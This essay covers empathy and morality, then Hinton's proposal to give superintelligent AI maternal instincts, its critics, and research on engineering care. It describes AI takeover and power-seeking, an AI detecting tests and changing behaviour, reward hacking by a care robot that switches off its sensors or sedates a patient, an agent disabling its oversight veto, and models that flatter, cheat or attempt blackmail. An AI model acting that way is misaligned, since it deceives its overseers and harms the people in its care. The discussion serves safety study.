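Psychopaths often treat others badly, which fits Prinz's theory as well as Churchland's. They lack empathy, but by Churchland's own description, quoted by The Agonist, they also lack remorse, embarrassment and shame. Their behaviour therefore may not show that morality requires empathy.

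Even if adults can make moral judgments without empathy, children may need it to become moral. Passos-Ferreira, in *In defense of empathy*, challenges Prinz on this point, and *From ape empathy to human morality?* argues that some forms of morality may depend on empathy during development. Researchers could test this by following children who show little early concern for others but feel anger and guilt normally. If these children grew up to be as honest and fair as their classmates, Prinz's view would be more convincing.

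Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?*, object that being moral involves more than making moral judgments. A tax inspector, for example, may know exactly what he owes everyone but fail to notice that a colleague has been crying.

### From what evolved to what we ought to do

Many philosophers hold that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Selection favoured mothers who fed their young, but it doesn't follow that mothers ought to feed their young. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that people ought to do whatever selection favoured. That premise is unacceptable, since selection probably also favoured male langurs that killed other males' infants.

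In Bregant's account, Churchland is replying to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought that if goodness and happiness were the same thing, "happiness is good" would tell us no more than "happiness is happiness". Churchland answers that two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. For example, light is electromagnetic radiation, but people talked about light long before anyone knew that.

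Bregant finds this plausible as far as it goes, but asks how anyone could know that goodness is the same thing as, say, pleasure. Experiments showed that water is H2O, and Churchland has to hold that evidence can establish moral facts too, but it is hard to imagine what the experiment would be. Bregant adds that Churchland doesn't say whether moral properties are identical to brain properties or only depend on them. And even if goodness were a natural property, knowing how care evolved wouldn't tell us which acts are good.

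The Agonist accepts Churchland's science for the sake of argument but concludes that her case fails, because people can examine a feeling and decide whether to act on it. An evolutionary account of how humans came to think would not settle which reasoning is correct, and the review makes the same point about conscience. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Churchland reads him as defending universal moral rules that resemble mathematical truths, but the review argues that he claims only that people can judge their instincts by standards that seem reasonable to them.

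This objection is hardest to answer when evolved feelings conflict. The Agonist points out that hostility to outsiders also has an evolutionary basis, yet Churchland condemns the separation of Honduran children from their parents at the US border. If both sympathy and hostility evolved, evolution alone can't be her reason for preferring sympathy. She could say that cruelty makes it harder for people to live together, but members of a group can live in peace with each other while mistreating outsiders, so she also needs the premise that outsiders matter.

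Churchland claims that understanding social life can help with moral dilemmas, not that science can solve them all. For example, in a place like the French charity hospital that Hrdy describes, knowing how attachment develops can help the staff protect babies, but they must already believe that babies deserve protection.

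## The proposal to give superintelligent AI maternal instincts

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, wants AI systems to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and thinks we will be safe only if it cares about us. Some critics object to his choice of a mother as the model of care, and he could answer most of these critics by choosing a different model of care. Other objections apply to any plan to make a powerful AI care about people. Such a system might override people's choices, and nobody has shown that it would go on caring.

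### Hinton's argument

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Hinton argued, according to Egan in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, that any smart AI system will soon also adopt the goals of staying alive and getting more control. Companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but Hinton expects them to find ways around any restriction. He said the systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He concluded that developers should build maternal instincts into AI.

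He does not expect intelligence to produce care by itself. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said in November 2026 that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things.

In Toronto in April 2026, Hinton said that AI systems must care more about people than about themselves. According to one of his slides, quoted by BetaKit, they should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He also said that only caring AI systems could protect people from rogue ones. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because AI is already so useful.

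At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that an AI able to rewrite its own code should not want to delete its drive to care (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). A mother whose baby is crying may want to sleep, he said, but she would not want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer.

Hinton admits he does not know how to build this drive, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) records that when he was asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". *Godfather of AI* (Egan) reports that in August 2026 he said we might manage it "because we're still in control". If so, developers have to build the drive before they lose that control.

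In the best-known recent attack on Hinton, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed all of Hinton's predictions as wrong, including his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). The attack does not address the maternal analogy. Hinton has also joined about 400 scientists in asking for international standards for containing AI models that can hack. This is consistent with his view that control will eventually fail, since containment could give researchers time to work on making AI care about people.

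### Whether a baby controls its mother

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Hinton spoke at Ai4, has pointed out that most people have no problem leading groups of people smarter than themselves. Harrison Dupré quotes his examples of political, business and military leaders with clever advisers in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. This is a fair objection to the claim that mothers and babies are the only model. But a president can dismiss an economist, who needs the job and is not vastly more intelligent than the president, whereas Hinton compares our position to that of a five-year-old supervising an adult.

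The claim that babies control their mothers is also doubtful. A baby's cry can get its mother out of bed at night, but when the baby screams at a vaccination, she holds it still. Crying affects when she acts, but she still decides what is good for the baby. Natural selection shaped both the cry and her response, and by Trivers's argument about weaning, it should also have favoured mothers who refuse some demands. A cuckoo chick gets food from its host by triggering a similar response, although feeding it does the host no good. An AI that responded to signs of distress could be just as easy to fool.

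Hinton could drop the word "control" and keep most of his argument. He needs an AI whose behaviour depends on people's welfare, as a mother's depends on her baby's. Our safety would then depend on the AI's motives, and we might have no way to correct it if it misjudged what was good for us. Babies cannot correct their mothers either, but natural selection corrected maternal behaviour over many generations, because mothers who ignored their young left fewer descendants. Developers may not get repeated attempts with a superintelligent AI. As Hinton says of AI, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." This problem applies to any caring system more powerful than the people it cares for.

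### Whether the instinct exists, and whether it is maternal

Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether there is a maternal instinct to copy. She points out that many women feel no immediate connection with their newborns, and that mothers often learn to love a baby over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who wrote that men constructed the idea of a ready-made instinct over decades and called it science. An essay on illuminem defends Hinton's metaphor by arguing that maternal behaviour has a deep biological basis.

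Both are partly right, since mice come to care for pups through practice as well as hormones. In a fuller quotation given in Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI*, Hinton credits hormones and social pressures as well as instincts. An AI that had learned to care would suit his purpose as well as one that had cared from the start, so this objection is mostly about the word "instinct".

Copying real mothers would still cause two problems. Mammal mothers sometimes neglect or kill their young when conditions are bad, so a faithful copy would include reasons to stop caring. Human mothers may also care for their children partly because of social pressure. Relatives, neighbours and courts can intervene when a mother neglects her child, but they could do little to a superintelligence.

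The journalist Marie Boran thinks the proposal is sexist, though not necessarily in intent. In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (2026), she argues that the proposal treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural. In *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), Rogelberg described Hinton's aim as giving AI the qualities of traditional femininity.

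This criticism is reasonable but affects only the metaphor. Hinton could say "parent" instead of "mother" without changing any step of his argument, and mammalian fathers and helpers probably use much the same brain system as mothers. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes the writer Gumbs, who suggests treating "mother" less as a gendered identity than as a possible action.

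Boran's other criticism would apply even if the proposal used a different metaphor. She argues that a small, privileged group of people builds AI and that their systems will reflect their own views and the interests of those who pay them. She wants governance and accountability instead of AI mothers. The two approaches are compatible, since a government could require companies to show that their systems care about people and still hold the companies responsible for any harm.

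But her argument raises the question of whom the AI would care for. Parents favour their own young, and nursing mice attack intruders. If one country built an AI devoted to its own citizens, the AI might treat everyone else as a threat. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that Hinton hopes for international cooperation because every country wants AI to support people, not replace them. Governments could agree on that and still each want an AI that puts their own people first.

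### Whether a computer could care

In his essay *Could AI Have Maternal Instincts?*, the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that computers lack what maternal instincts require. Boran summarises these requirements as chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. She adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that this would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed.

If Thagard means that care requires particular chemicals, the objection seems too strong. Prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors still raise pups, so some of the chemistry is dispensable even in mammals. Hinton's proposal only requires something in the AI to do what hormones and neurons do in a mother, which is to make another's welfare matter more to her than her own comfort.

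SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) describes a proposal by Man and Damasio for how a machine might have something like feelings without a body's chemistry. The machine would keep its internal state within safe limits, much as an animal regulates its temperature, and its awareness of that state would be the robotic version of feeling. But Man and Damasio expect these feelings to motivate the machine to preserve itself, and Hinton wants its care for people to outweigh that motive.

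Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard about the biochemical problem but adds that simulated emotion is strategic. This second objection is more serious. A con man can be attentive to a rich widow for years, until she changes her will. If an AI behaved kindly only because training had rewarded kindness, it might stop when kindness was no longer rewarded.

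Hinton shares this worry. At Starmus he spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI realises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour to pass. Field also reports his warning that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. Developers therefore could not confirm that an AI cared about people just by watching it behave well. This difficulty applies to any plan to make AI care about people, not only to the maternal proposal.

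Whether the AI would feel anything is a separate question from whether it would protect people, since it might do so reliably without feelings or neglect them despite being conscious. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), Hinton thinks that some existing systems may have subjective experiences, while Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in October 2026 that none is conscious.

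### Whether care would last without kinship or need

A mother shares genes with her baby, but an AI would share none with us. LeCun has a partial answer to this objection, reported in The Decoder. He observes that, as a side effect of parental instincts, humans and many other species also protect and befriend helpless or cute animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. Virgin laboratory mice likewise retrieve unfamiliar pups. Shared genes explain why selection produced parental care, but a carer doesn't need to detect them or know they exist. An AI's designers would have to supply the motive that selection supplied in mammals.

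Still, our kindness to other species is not an encouraging model. The same family may dote on a kitten and eat lamb. Hinton said at Starmus that we think we are more intelligent than chickens and so do not consider them worthy of rights. An AI that cared about people this way might treat a few of us very well and the rest badly.

Babies also grow up, and mammal mothers wean them, whereas people might depend on a superintelligent AI indefinitely. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) instead compares the AI to adults who feel compelled to look after senile parents. Such parents will not recover or repay the care, so their position is closer to the one we would likely be in. But many of these adults are grateful for their own upbringing, and others don't help at all. The paper therefore proposes that people raise the AI first, treating it with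 compassion so that it becomes "securely attached" to them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also puts people in the parents' role, suggesting in a column for the Association for Psychological Science that AI researchers learn from the parents, grandparents and teachers who bring up children.

Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, prefers building collaborative relationships between people and AI to instilling human values in it, according to Egan's 2025 report. Collaboration can be stable without parental feeling, but usually only while both sides gain. In Roberts's model of interdependence, helping benefits the helper only if the helper has a large enough stake in the recipient, and an AI that needed nothing from people would have no stake in them. Shear's approach might work while AI still needs people. Hinton worries about what happens afterwards, and parental care is the better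 model for that stage because a parent can want a child's good without expecting anything back.

### Whether a caring superior would respect adults

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and she said nobody should be asked, or should choose, to give up their dignity. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because, as Boran quotes him, "you can't fire your mother". Li's objection helps explain why being unable to fire an AI is alarming as well as reassuring.

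Suppose a man of 60 decides to sail alone around the world. A friend who cares about him might try to talk him out of it. A good mother would stop a three-year-old who wanted to take a boat out. An AI that cared for the man as a mother cares for a toddler would keep him ashore, and he could not appeal to anyone more powerful.

Hinton could reply that good parents give their children more freedom as they grow up, and that an AI could care about people's choices as well as their safety, just as an adult looking after a parent with dementia may try to honour wishes the parent expressed years earlier. But it is unclear from the mother-and-baby analogy when we would count as grown up, and the slide about our "rather limited potential" suggests we might never. Designers would have to decide when the AI may overrule someone, which is much harder than telling it to keep people safe and happy.

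Even if the AI let the man sail, he would be free only because it chose to let him. Li's concern for agency therefore applies to any AI that people cannot overrule, however kind it is.

Hinton thinks the alternative is worse: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Harrison Dupré doubts that domination and mothering are the only options, and Hinton has not shown that they are. People could also decline to build superintelligence, as he has urged. If somebody builds it anyway and control fails, people would have a reason to accept a real loss of agency, because being looked after would be far better than being killed.

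LeCun's own proposal would give people more say than Hinton's. In a post quoted by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are*, he called Hinton's idea "a simplified version" of what he had argued for years. He would hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, and he would add many simple rules, such as not running people over.

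LeCun and Hinton agree less than this suggests. Hinton expects attempts to keep AI submissive to fail, while LeCun would build submission into how the system works. They disagree about whether a much more intelligent system could get around the way it was built, and neither has shown whether it could.

LeCun's two main guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. If a drunk man tells his household robot to fetch the car keys, the robot can't obey him without putting him and others at risk. Putting empathy first brings back the problem of an AI that overrules adults, but putting submission first lets people use the AI to hurt themselves or others.

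### Whether a caring system would keep its care

In an interview described in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said that an AI with deeply embedded maternal instincts would not abandon them even if it could rewrite its own code. He compared such an AI to human mothers, most of whom would never switch off their instincts, even though life might be easier without them.

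The idea is that a system judges a change to its values by the values it has now. Suppose a mother could take a pill that ended her concern for her baby. She would gain 5 units of comfort and the baby would suffer 2 units of harm. If she gives the baby's harm four times the weight of her own comfort, the pill is worth 5 − (4 × 2) = −3 to her, so she refuses it. If she weighs them equally, it is worth 5 − 2 = +3, so she takes it. An AI that cared about people only a little might therefore choose to stop caring, which is why Hinton wants it to care about them more than about itself.

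This reasoning is plausible, but it applies equally to mistaken values. If an AI believed people were best off permanently sedated, it would see any attempt to change its mind as a threat to them. Caring also would not remove the two goals that worried Hinton at the start. A mother has good reason to stay alive and keep control of her household for her baby's sake, and a devoted AI would have similar reasons to seek power.

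Later training might also change an AI so that it loses its care without choosing to. Balogh studied this in a small simulated world where people ask for water and a "child" network earns reward from its own task. A "mother" network first teaches the child which actions are acceptable, then leaves. A fixed veto then blocks unacceptable actions whenever an acceptable one is available. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even though they kept learning.

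Making harmful actions less attractive was not always enough. In one calculation, Balogh cut the value of a harmful action by 1% and gave the child a reward of 10 for its own task. Ignoring an urgent request for water was then worth 189.56 to the child, more than the 184.48 for bringing the water.

Balogh also calculated when the child would switch off its mother during training, if it could. Under the paper's formula and settings, the child would do this in response to an urgent request if the reward for bringing water were less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. As with the mother and the pill, an agent with a weak motive to care would not preserve that motive.

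These results support the claim that learned care can survive further learning, but only in a tiny world and under strict conditions. Balogh did not test whether a child more capable than its mother would behave the same way, and says there is no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. The veto works because the child cannot remove it, which makes it more like LeCun's guardrails than like the instincts of a mother who could give them up but doesn't want to.

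At Ai4, Hinton said only that "most" caring AI systems would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct. If there were thousands of such systems, even a small proportion that did want to could be dangerous. He relies on the caring systems to protect people from the others, which would work only if the caring systems were powerful enough to defeat them.

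## What an engineered drive to care for humans would need

Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build the maternal drive he wants AI systems to have. In an animal, the drive to care depends on several abilities that usually work together, and engineers would have to supply each of them. The hardest part would be making a person's welfare matter to the machine. Designers can reward a machine only for something that they or the machine can measure, and it may be easier for the machine to change the measurement than to help the person.

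### The parts of a drive to care

| Part | In an animal | Possible counterpart in a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting need | Mice respond to a pup's calls and to the odour of a frightened cagemate | A model that estimates how someone is from their words, face and circumstances |
| Valuing its relief | Dopamine makes mice seek contact with pups | A reward that rises when the person's estimated welfare improves |
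| Learning who and what matters | A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb | Training that settles whose welfare counts and what is good for them |
| Choosing actions | A mouse licks the sore spot that its cagemate cannot reach | Planning that predicts what each action would do to the person |
| Settling conflicts | Hunger turns many virgin female mice against pups | Weights for different goals, or a rule that forbids some actions |

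A machine can have some of these parts without the others. A language model can tell from a message that its writer is frightened, but a con man can do that too without caring about the writer. Balogh, who tested learned care in a small simulated world, proved that detection and skill don't produce care by themselves. If a learner's objective and inputs leave out what happens to other people, changing which outcomes count as harmful doesn't change the behaviour it learns. Concern for others therefore has to come from outside the learner's own objective.

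Choosing actions requires looking ahead. In one of Balogh's examples, someone needs water within two steps, but the only water available is poisoned. If the agent spends a step on its own task, nobody is harmed immediately, so a measure of immediate harm gives this action a perfect score of 1. But the delay leaves too little time to fetch clean water, so a measure that includes future harm gives it only 0.2. Only replacing the water at once keeps the score at 1.

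The people an AI cares for may also have conflicting interests. When an action affects several people, Balogh's agent judges it by the score of whoever does worst. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for a majority, but it is a moral choice that designers would have to defend. They could not settle it by copying a parent's drive, especially since parents favour their own young.

### Byrnes's steering and learning systems

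Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, studies how to make AI safe if engineers build a system that learns much as the brain does. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, acquires its knowledge during an animal's lifetime. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify how it works, and it sends the learning system rewards and punishments, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

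Reinforcement learning in computers works similarly. A program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that raise its reward, a number that programmers define. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes distinguishes drives that general intelligence plausibly needs, such as curiosity, from other human drives, such as the drive to be kind to friends. If he is right, programmers could build a very capable AI with no drive to be kind.

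The division is less clear in mice. The medial preoptic area (MPOA) is part of the hypothalamus, so it belongs to the steering system, but both pregnancy and repeated contact with pups change how its neurons respond. Byrnes could say that genes also specify the changes caused by pregnancy, but the effects of contact are harder to reconcile with a steering system that doesn't learn.

Byrnes's main problem is how a steering system that genes specify can respond to ideas that an animal learns. A woman feels bad when she hears that her friend has failed a driving test, but her genes contain nothing about driving tests. Her learning system has acquired the idea, and the steering system has no list of what its patterns of activity mean. Byrnes proposes this solution:

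1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. Other circuits, many of them in the amygdala, learn which thoughts accompany such reactions. The thought of an absent friend can then switch on the signal too.
3. The signal briefly turns the brain's attention away from its own body.
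4. The steering system treats any feeling in the current thought as the other person's. It then gives a reward if a friend seems happy and a punishment if a friend seems to suffer, and does the reverse for enemies.

Byrnes is confident about the first two steps and fairly confident about the others, but he calls the specific social instincts he builds from them speculative. He guesses that the signal comes from cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. If he is right, parenting and comforting might share neurons because both involve thinking about another animal. That would fit an origin in general social circuits at least as well as a parental one. But nobody has found the signal, and Byrnes says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his theory needs much more experimental data.

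### Why copying human instincts could go wrong

An exact copy of human social instincts would include spite and the pursuit of status. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that programmers should leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them. He also warns that human instincts normally develop in a human body and culture, so the same reward might produce different behaviour in an AI.

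A newborn's brain may need only rough detectors for faces, voices and soft touch, because nearly everything that sets them off is a person. An AI that meets people mostly through text would need some other way to learn whom to care for. It might ignore people who seem unlike its training examples, or devote resources to caring for objects such as teddy bears.

Even sympathy has harmful effects. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that if another person's suffering is unpleasant to us, we have a reason to relieve it, but also a reason to look away or tell ourselves that the person is fine, doesn't matter, or deserves it.

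Byrnes expects a reward for other people's pleasure to have a more extreme result in an AI. The AI might keep everyone permanently drugged, because that would produce the most pleasure. He thinks a second drive counteracts this tendency in humans. We enjoy the approval of people we admire, even when we only imagine it, and this makes us proud of being honest and respecting other people's wishes.

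It is unclear whether that second drive would restrain an AI much more powerful than people, and Byrnes gives arguments on both sides without settling the matter. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AI that could make sure nobody caught it might not feel that shame. But people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon hero, even though neither will catch them.

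This is why Byrnes wants to understand how the instincts work before anyone copies them. Otherwise programmers couldn't tell which parts make people kind, or which of those parts depend on living among equals. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he also considers shaping an AI's desires directly instead of copying the instincts, for instance by making it want to obey the law.

### Learning about care from text

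Language models learn about care differently. Developers first train a model to predict text written by people, including stories and conversations in which people look after one another. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly.

Training a model on human-written text largely avoids the problem Byrnes set out to solve, because the text already connects words such as "grief" with situations and suitable responses. The text also contains many judgments about adults, such as when a friend should respect a risky decision. A reward modelled on a mother's response to her baby would contain none of these judgments.

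But a model can learn what a caring person would say without acquiring a motive to help, just as an actor can play a devoted nurse by knowing what nurses do. Byrnes says that making a brain-like AI safe is a different and much harder problem than making today's language models safe. In *Reward Function Design*, however, he extends one of his worries to any future language model that gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning.

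That worry concerns rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. If a company punishes a model whenever it catches the model lying, the model could learn not to lie or learn not to get caught, since either would avoid the punishment. Byrnes's proposed human circuit differs because it responds partly to what a person is thinking, so someone can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody else knows about.

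The two approaches could complement each other. A language model's knowledge could help a machine estimate how people are doing, and a separate reward could make their welfare matter to it. The estimate would then have to be very accurate.

### Silencing distress instead of relieving it

Suppose a robot looks after a woman who lives alone and has an infected wound on her foot. Every hour, its sensors score the distress in her face and voice from 0 to 10, and the robot loses one point of reward for each point of distress. If nobody treats her, her distress will score 8 every hour for the next ten hours, and the robot will lose 80 points.

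Cleaning the wound would raise her distress to 9 for two hours and then lower it to 1 for eight hours, a total of 26. The robot could instead keep her heavily sedated, at 1 throughout for a total of 10, or switch off its camera and microphone.

| Action | Distress the sensors record | Distress estimated from all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Switch off the sensors | 0 | 80 |
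| Keep her sedated | 10 | 10 |
| Clean the wound | 26 | 26 |

A robot rewarded for seeing less human distress would switch off its sensors. Even if the sensors were always on, the robot could scold the person in its care until she learned to hide her pain.

The designers could instead reward the robot for her estimated welfare, using everything the robot knows, including that she has an untreated wound. Switching off the sensors would no longer help, since the estimate would stay at 80. But the estimate counts only how much distress she feels, so sedation, at 10, still scores better than cleaning the wound, at 26, even though she may care about being awake when her daughter visits.

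The designers could subtract points for each hour she loses to sedation. If they subtract 1 point an hour, the total penalty for sedation is 20 and the robot still chooses it. If they subtract 2, the penalty is 30 and the robot cleans the wound instead. The choice changes at 1.6 points an hour, and the designers could not work out how much to subtract by examining her foot. They would need similar values for her privacy, her company and her wish to do things for herself.

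Asking her would help, but her answers may change as she lives with the robot. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) argues that people partly discover what matters to them by acting on it, so their values are not fixed before care begins, ready to be encoded. A powerful AI could "spoil" people by leaving them nothing to do.

A careless estimate could also reward the robot for not looking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman has a sore on her back. The sore would cause 50 points of distress if untreated and 10 if the robot found and treated it.

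- If the estimate allows for sores the robot hasn't seen, not looking costs 0.3 × 50 = 15 points and looking costs 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot looks.
- If the estimate counts only sores the robot has seen, not looking costs nothing and looking still costs 3, so the robot never turns her over.

Balogh's agent assumes the worst when it doesn't know what an action will lead to. A similar rule would make the robot look, but an agent that always assumed the worst might be too cautious to be useful.

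Estimated welfare is therefore a better reward than visible distress, but the estimate still differs from the woman's real welfare. A robot that searches for the highest-scoring action will tend to find actions whose estimated benefit to her is too high.

### Agents that feel a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested how simulated agents come to help each other. Each agent had an energy level to maintain and was rewarded for moving closer to the right level. In the simplest of three settings, one agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner who couldn't get food otherwise. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low.

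The experiment compared four kinds of helper. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy. The third could not see its partner's energy, but its reward counted the partner's hunger at half the weight of its own. The fourth could see its partner's energy and had the same reward as the third.

Only the coupled agents learned to share. Seeing the partner's need made almost no difference without the coupling. Coupled agents that couldn't see the need passed food very often, whether or not the partner was hungry, while those that could see it were more selective.

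The weights explain why the coupled agents helped. By the formula Yoshida and Man used, an agent's penalty is about 2.9 higher at low energy than at high energy. When only the partner is hungry, feeding it lowers the helper's penalty by half that amount, or about 1.5. Going without food gives the helper a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which is an expected penalty of about 0.3. A helper that looks one step ahead should therefore share at any weight above about 0.1.

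The agents predictably helped when helping was part of their reward. The results are useful because they clearly separate detecting a partner's hunger from being motivated to relieve it. It also matters that the agents could eat the food or pass it on, but could not cheat by making a hungry partner look well fed.

In another experiment, the helpers had to infer a partner's energy from its outward expression. Each helper learned how its own energy affected its expression, then used that to read its partner's. In one setting, pairs with a coupled helper that learned this survived for more than 2,000 steps on average, compared with about 350 when the helper could only observe. But the method assumed that both agents expressed hunger identically. An AI doesn't share our faces or bodies, so it would have to learn about our feelings some other way.

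In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest that designers might not have to add concern for others directly. They argue that an agent that can be damaged and die has to keep its future options open. If it needs others to do this, it has a reason to protect them, and it may come to treat them as part of itself. They did not test this theoretical proposal.

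One of Yoshida and Man's settings comes close to testing whether vulnerability and mutual need are enough for agents to learn to help each other. Either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it, so each had a stake in the other's survival. Agents without coupling still did not learn to help, although accidents were rare and a longer experiment might have had a different result.

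### Care and emotion inside language models

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) reports an attempt to bring a language model's representations of itself and of others closer together. The researchers gave a model matching inputs about itself and about someone else, compared the internal activity each produced, and adjusted the model to make the two patterns more alike. They did this with three models, five times each, and tested every version on 250 examples of a scenario in which it could deceive someone. The training made the models deceive less often.

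A model that deceives less doesn't necessarily care more, since it might have become more honest because it no longer keeps track of what the other person doesn't know. Too much overlap between how it represents itself and others would also make helping harder. A nurse, for example, has to know which of two people is in pain.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes also rejects the idea that similar representations of self and other automatically produce empathy. He argues that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta and dislikes tofu. He thinks a learner whose reward depends only on its own pain would soon stop responding to other people's pain. If so, an overlap between self and other created by training would need something to maintain it.

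In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied representations that a model acquired without such training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity on the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave a pattern for each emotion, which they could look for in the model's activity on other text or add to that activity.

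The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, they changed when the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking went from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the message differed. The "loving" pattern became active in response to all 12 messages in a test set, including one about a child's first steps and one about a break-in.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, drawn from a list of 64, and scored each activity by the model's choices. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The patterns therefore affect the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues report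 that the patterns also affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or attempts blackmail.

This is good evidence that something like an emotion influences the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of a drive to care. The model chose between descriptions and gave up nothing to do so. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. A parent's concern, by contrast, continues while the child is asleep. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything, and the Luo Lab at Stanford University considers it debatable whether we can learn anything about emotion in brains from them.

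### How to tell whether the motive is care

A home robot that calls an ambulance might care about the patient, but it might also be seeking approval, avoiding punishment or imitating the carers in its training data. In most situations these motives produce the same behaviour.

Ordinary tests may miss large errors. Balogh trained one network to judge another's actions, using only the actions that the second network usually took. The first network's error was about one in a million on those actions, but between 13% and 27% when he tested it on every possible action in every situation. Training it on actions that the second network had not chosen removed the problem, but the world he used was small enough to check completely.

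Situations that separate the motives would provide better evidence. Researchers could remove the signs of distress but leave the need, such as by having the robot find someone unconscious in a room with a gas leak. They could also give it an easy way to hide a problem, or ask it a question where the user will dislike the most helpful answer. A robot that cares should still help in these situations, while one that wants good ratings should do worse when helping would lose it approval. This resembles giving a mouse a quiet nest to retreat to and seeing whether it keeps returning to an injured cagemate.

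An AI could behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so researchers also need evidence from inside the system. They could look for its representations of a person's welfare and of that person's approval, and change one at a time. If its plans followed welfare even when the two conflicted, that would be much stronger evidence of care than good behaviour alone. This method has the same limits as silencing neurons in mice.

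Even a positive result could leave open whether the AI wanted people to do well for their own sake or protected them because it needed them for another goal. Researchers could test this by changing the system so that people were no longer useful to it and checking whether it still protected them.

### Which conclusions depend on parental care

Most of these problems would remain even if kindness to strangers had nothing to do with parenting. A robot could switch off its sensors whether its designers took their inspiration from mothers, friends or hunting partners. Estimates of welfare would still be imperfect, and good behaviour would still have several possible motives. Yoshida and Man's result doesn't depend on a parental origin either, because their agents had no young.

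The parental hypothesis matters if engineers copy the parental care system hoping to produce care for adults. Even then, they would need to know how the brain works now, not which behaviour evolved first. If the same circuits make an animal look after its young and comfort adults, a copy might do both. If comforting depends partly on a separate path, such as the vasopressin path in mice, a copy of the parental system might respond strongly to babies and much less to adults.

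Byrnes's account does not require the parental hypothesis to be true. He derives compassion from a general response to other people and thinks love probably depends on a separate circuit. If he is right, engineers who copied a mother's love might leave out much of what makes people kind to their friends, and would have to build that separately.

How human kindness evolved matters least for language models. They learn about care from what people have written, and that text would be the same whether kindness began with mothers caring for their young or with hunting partners helping each other.
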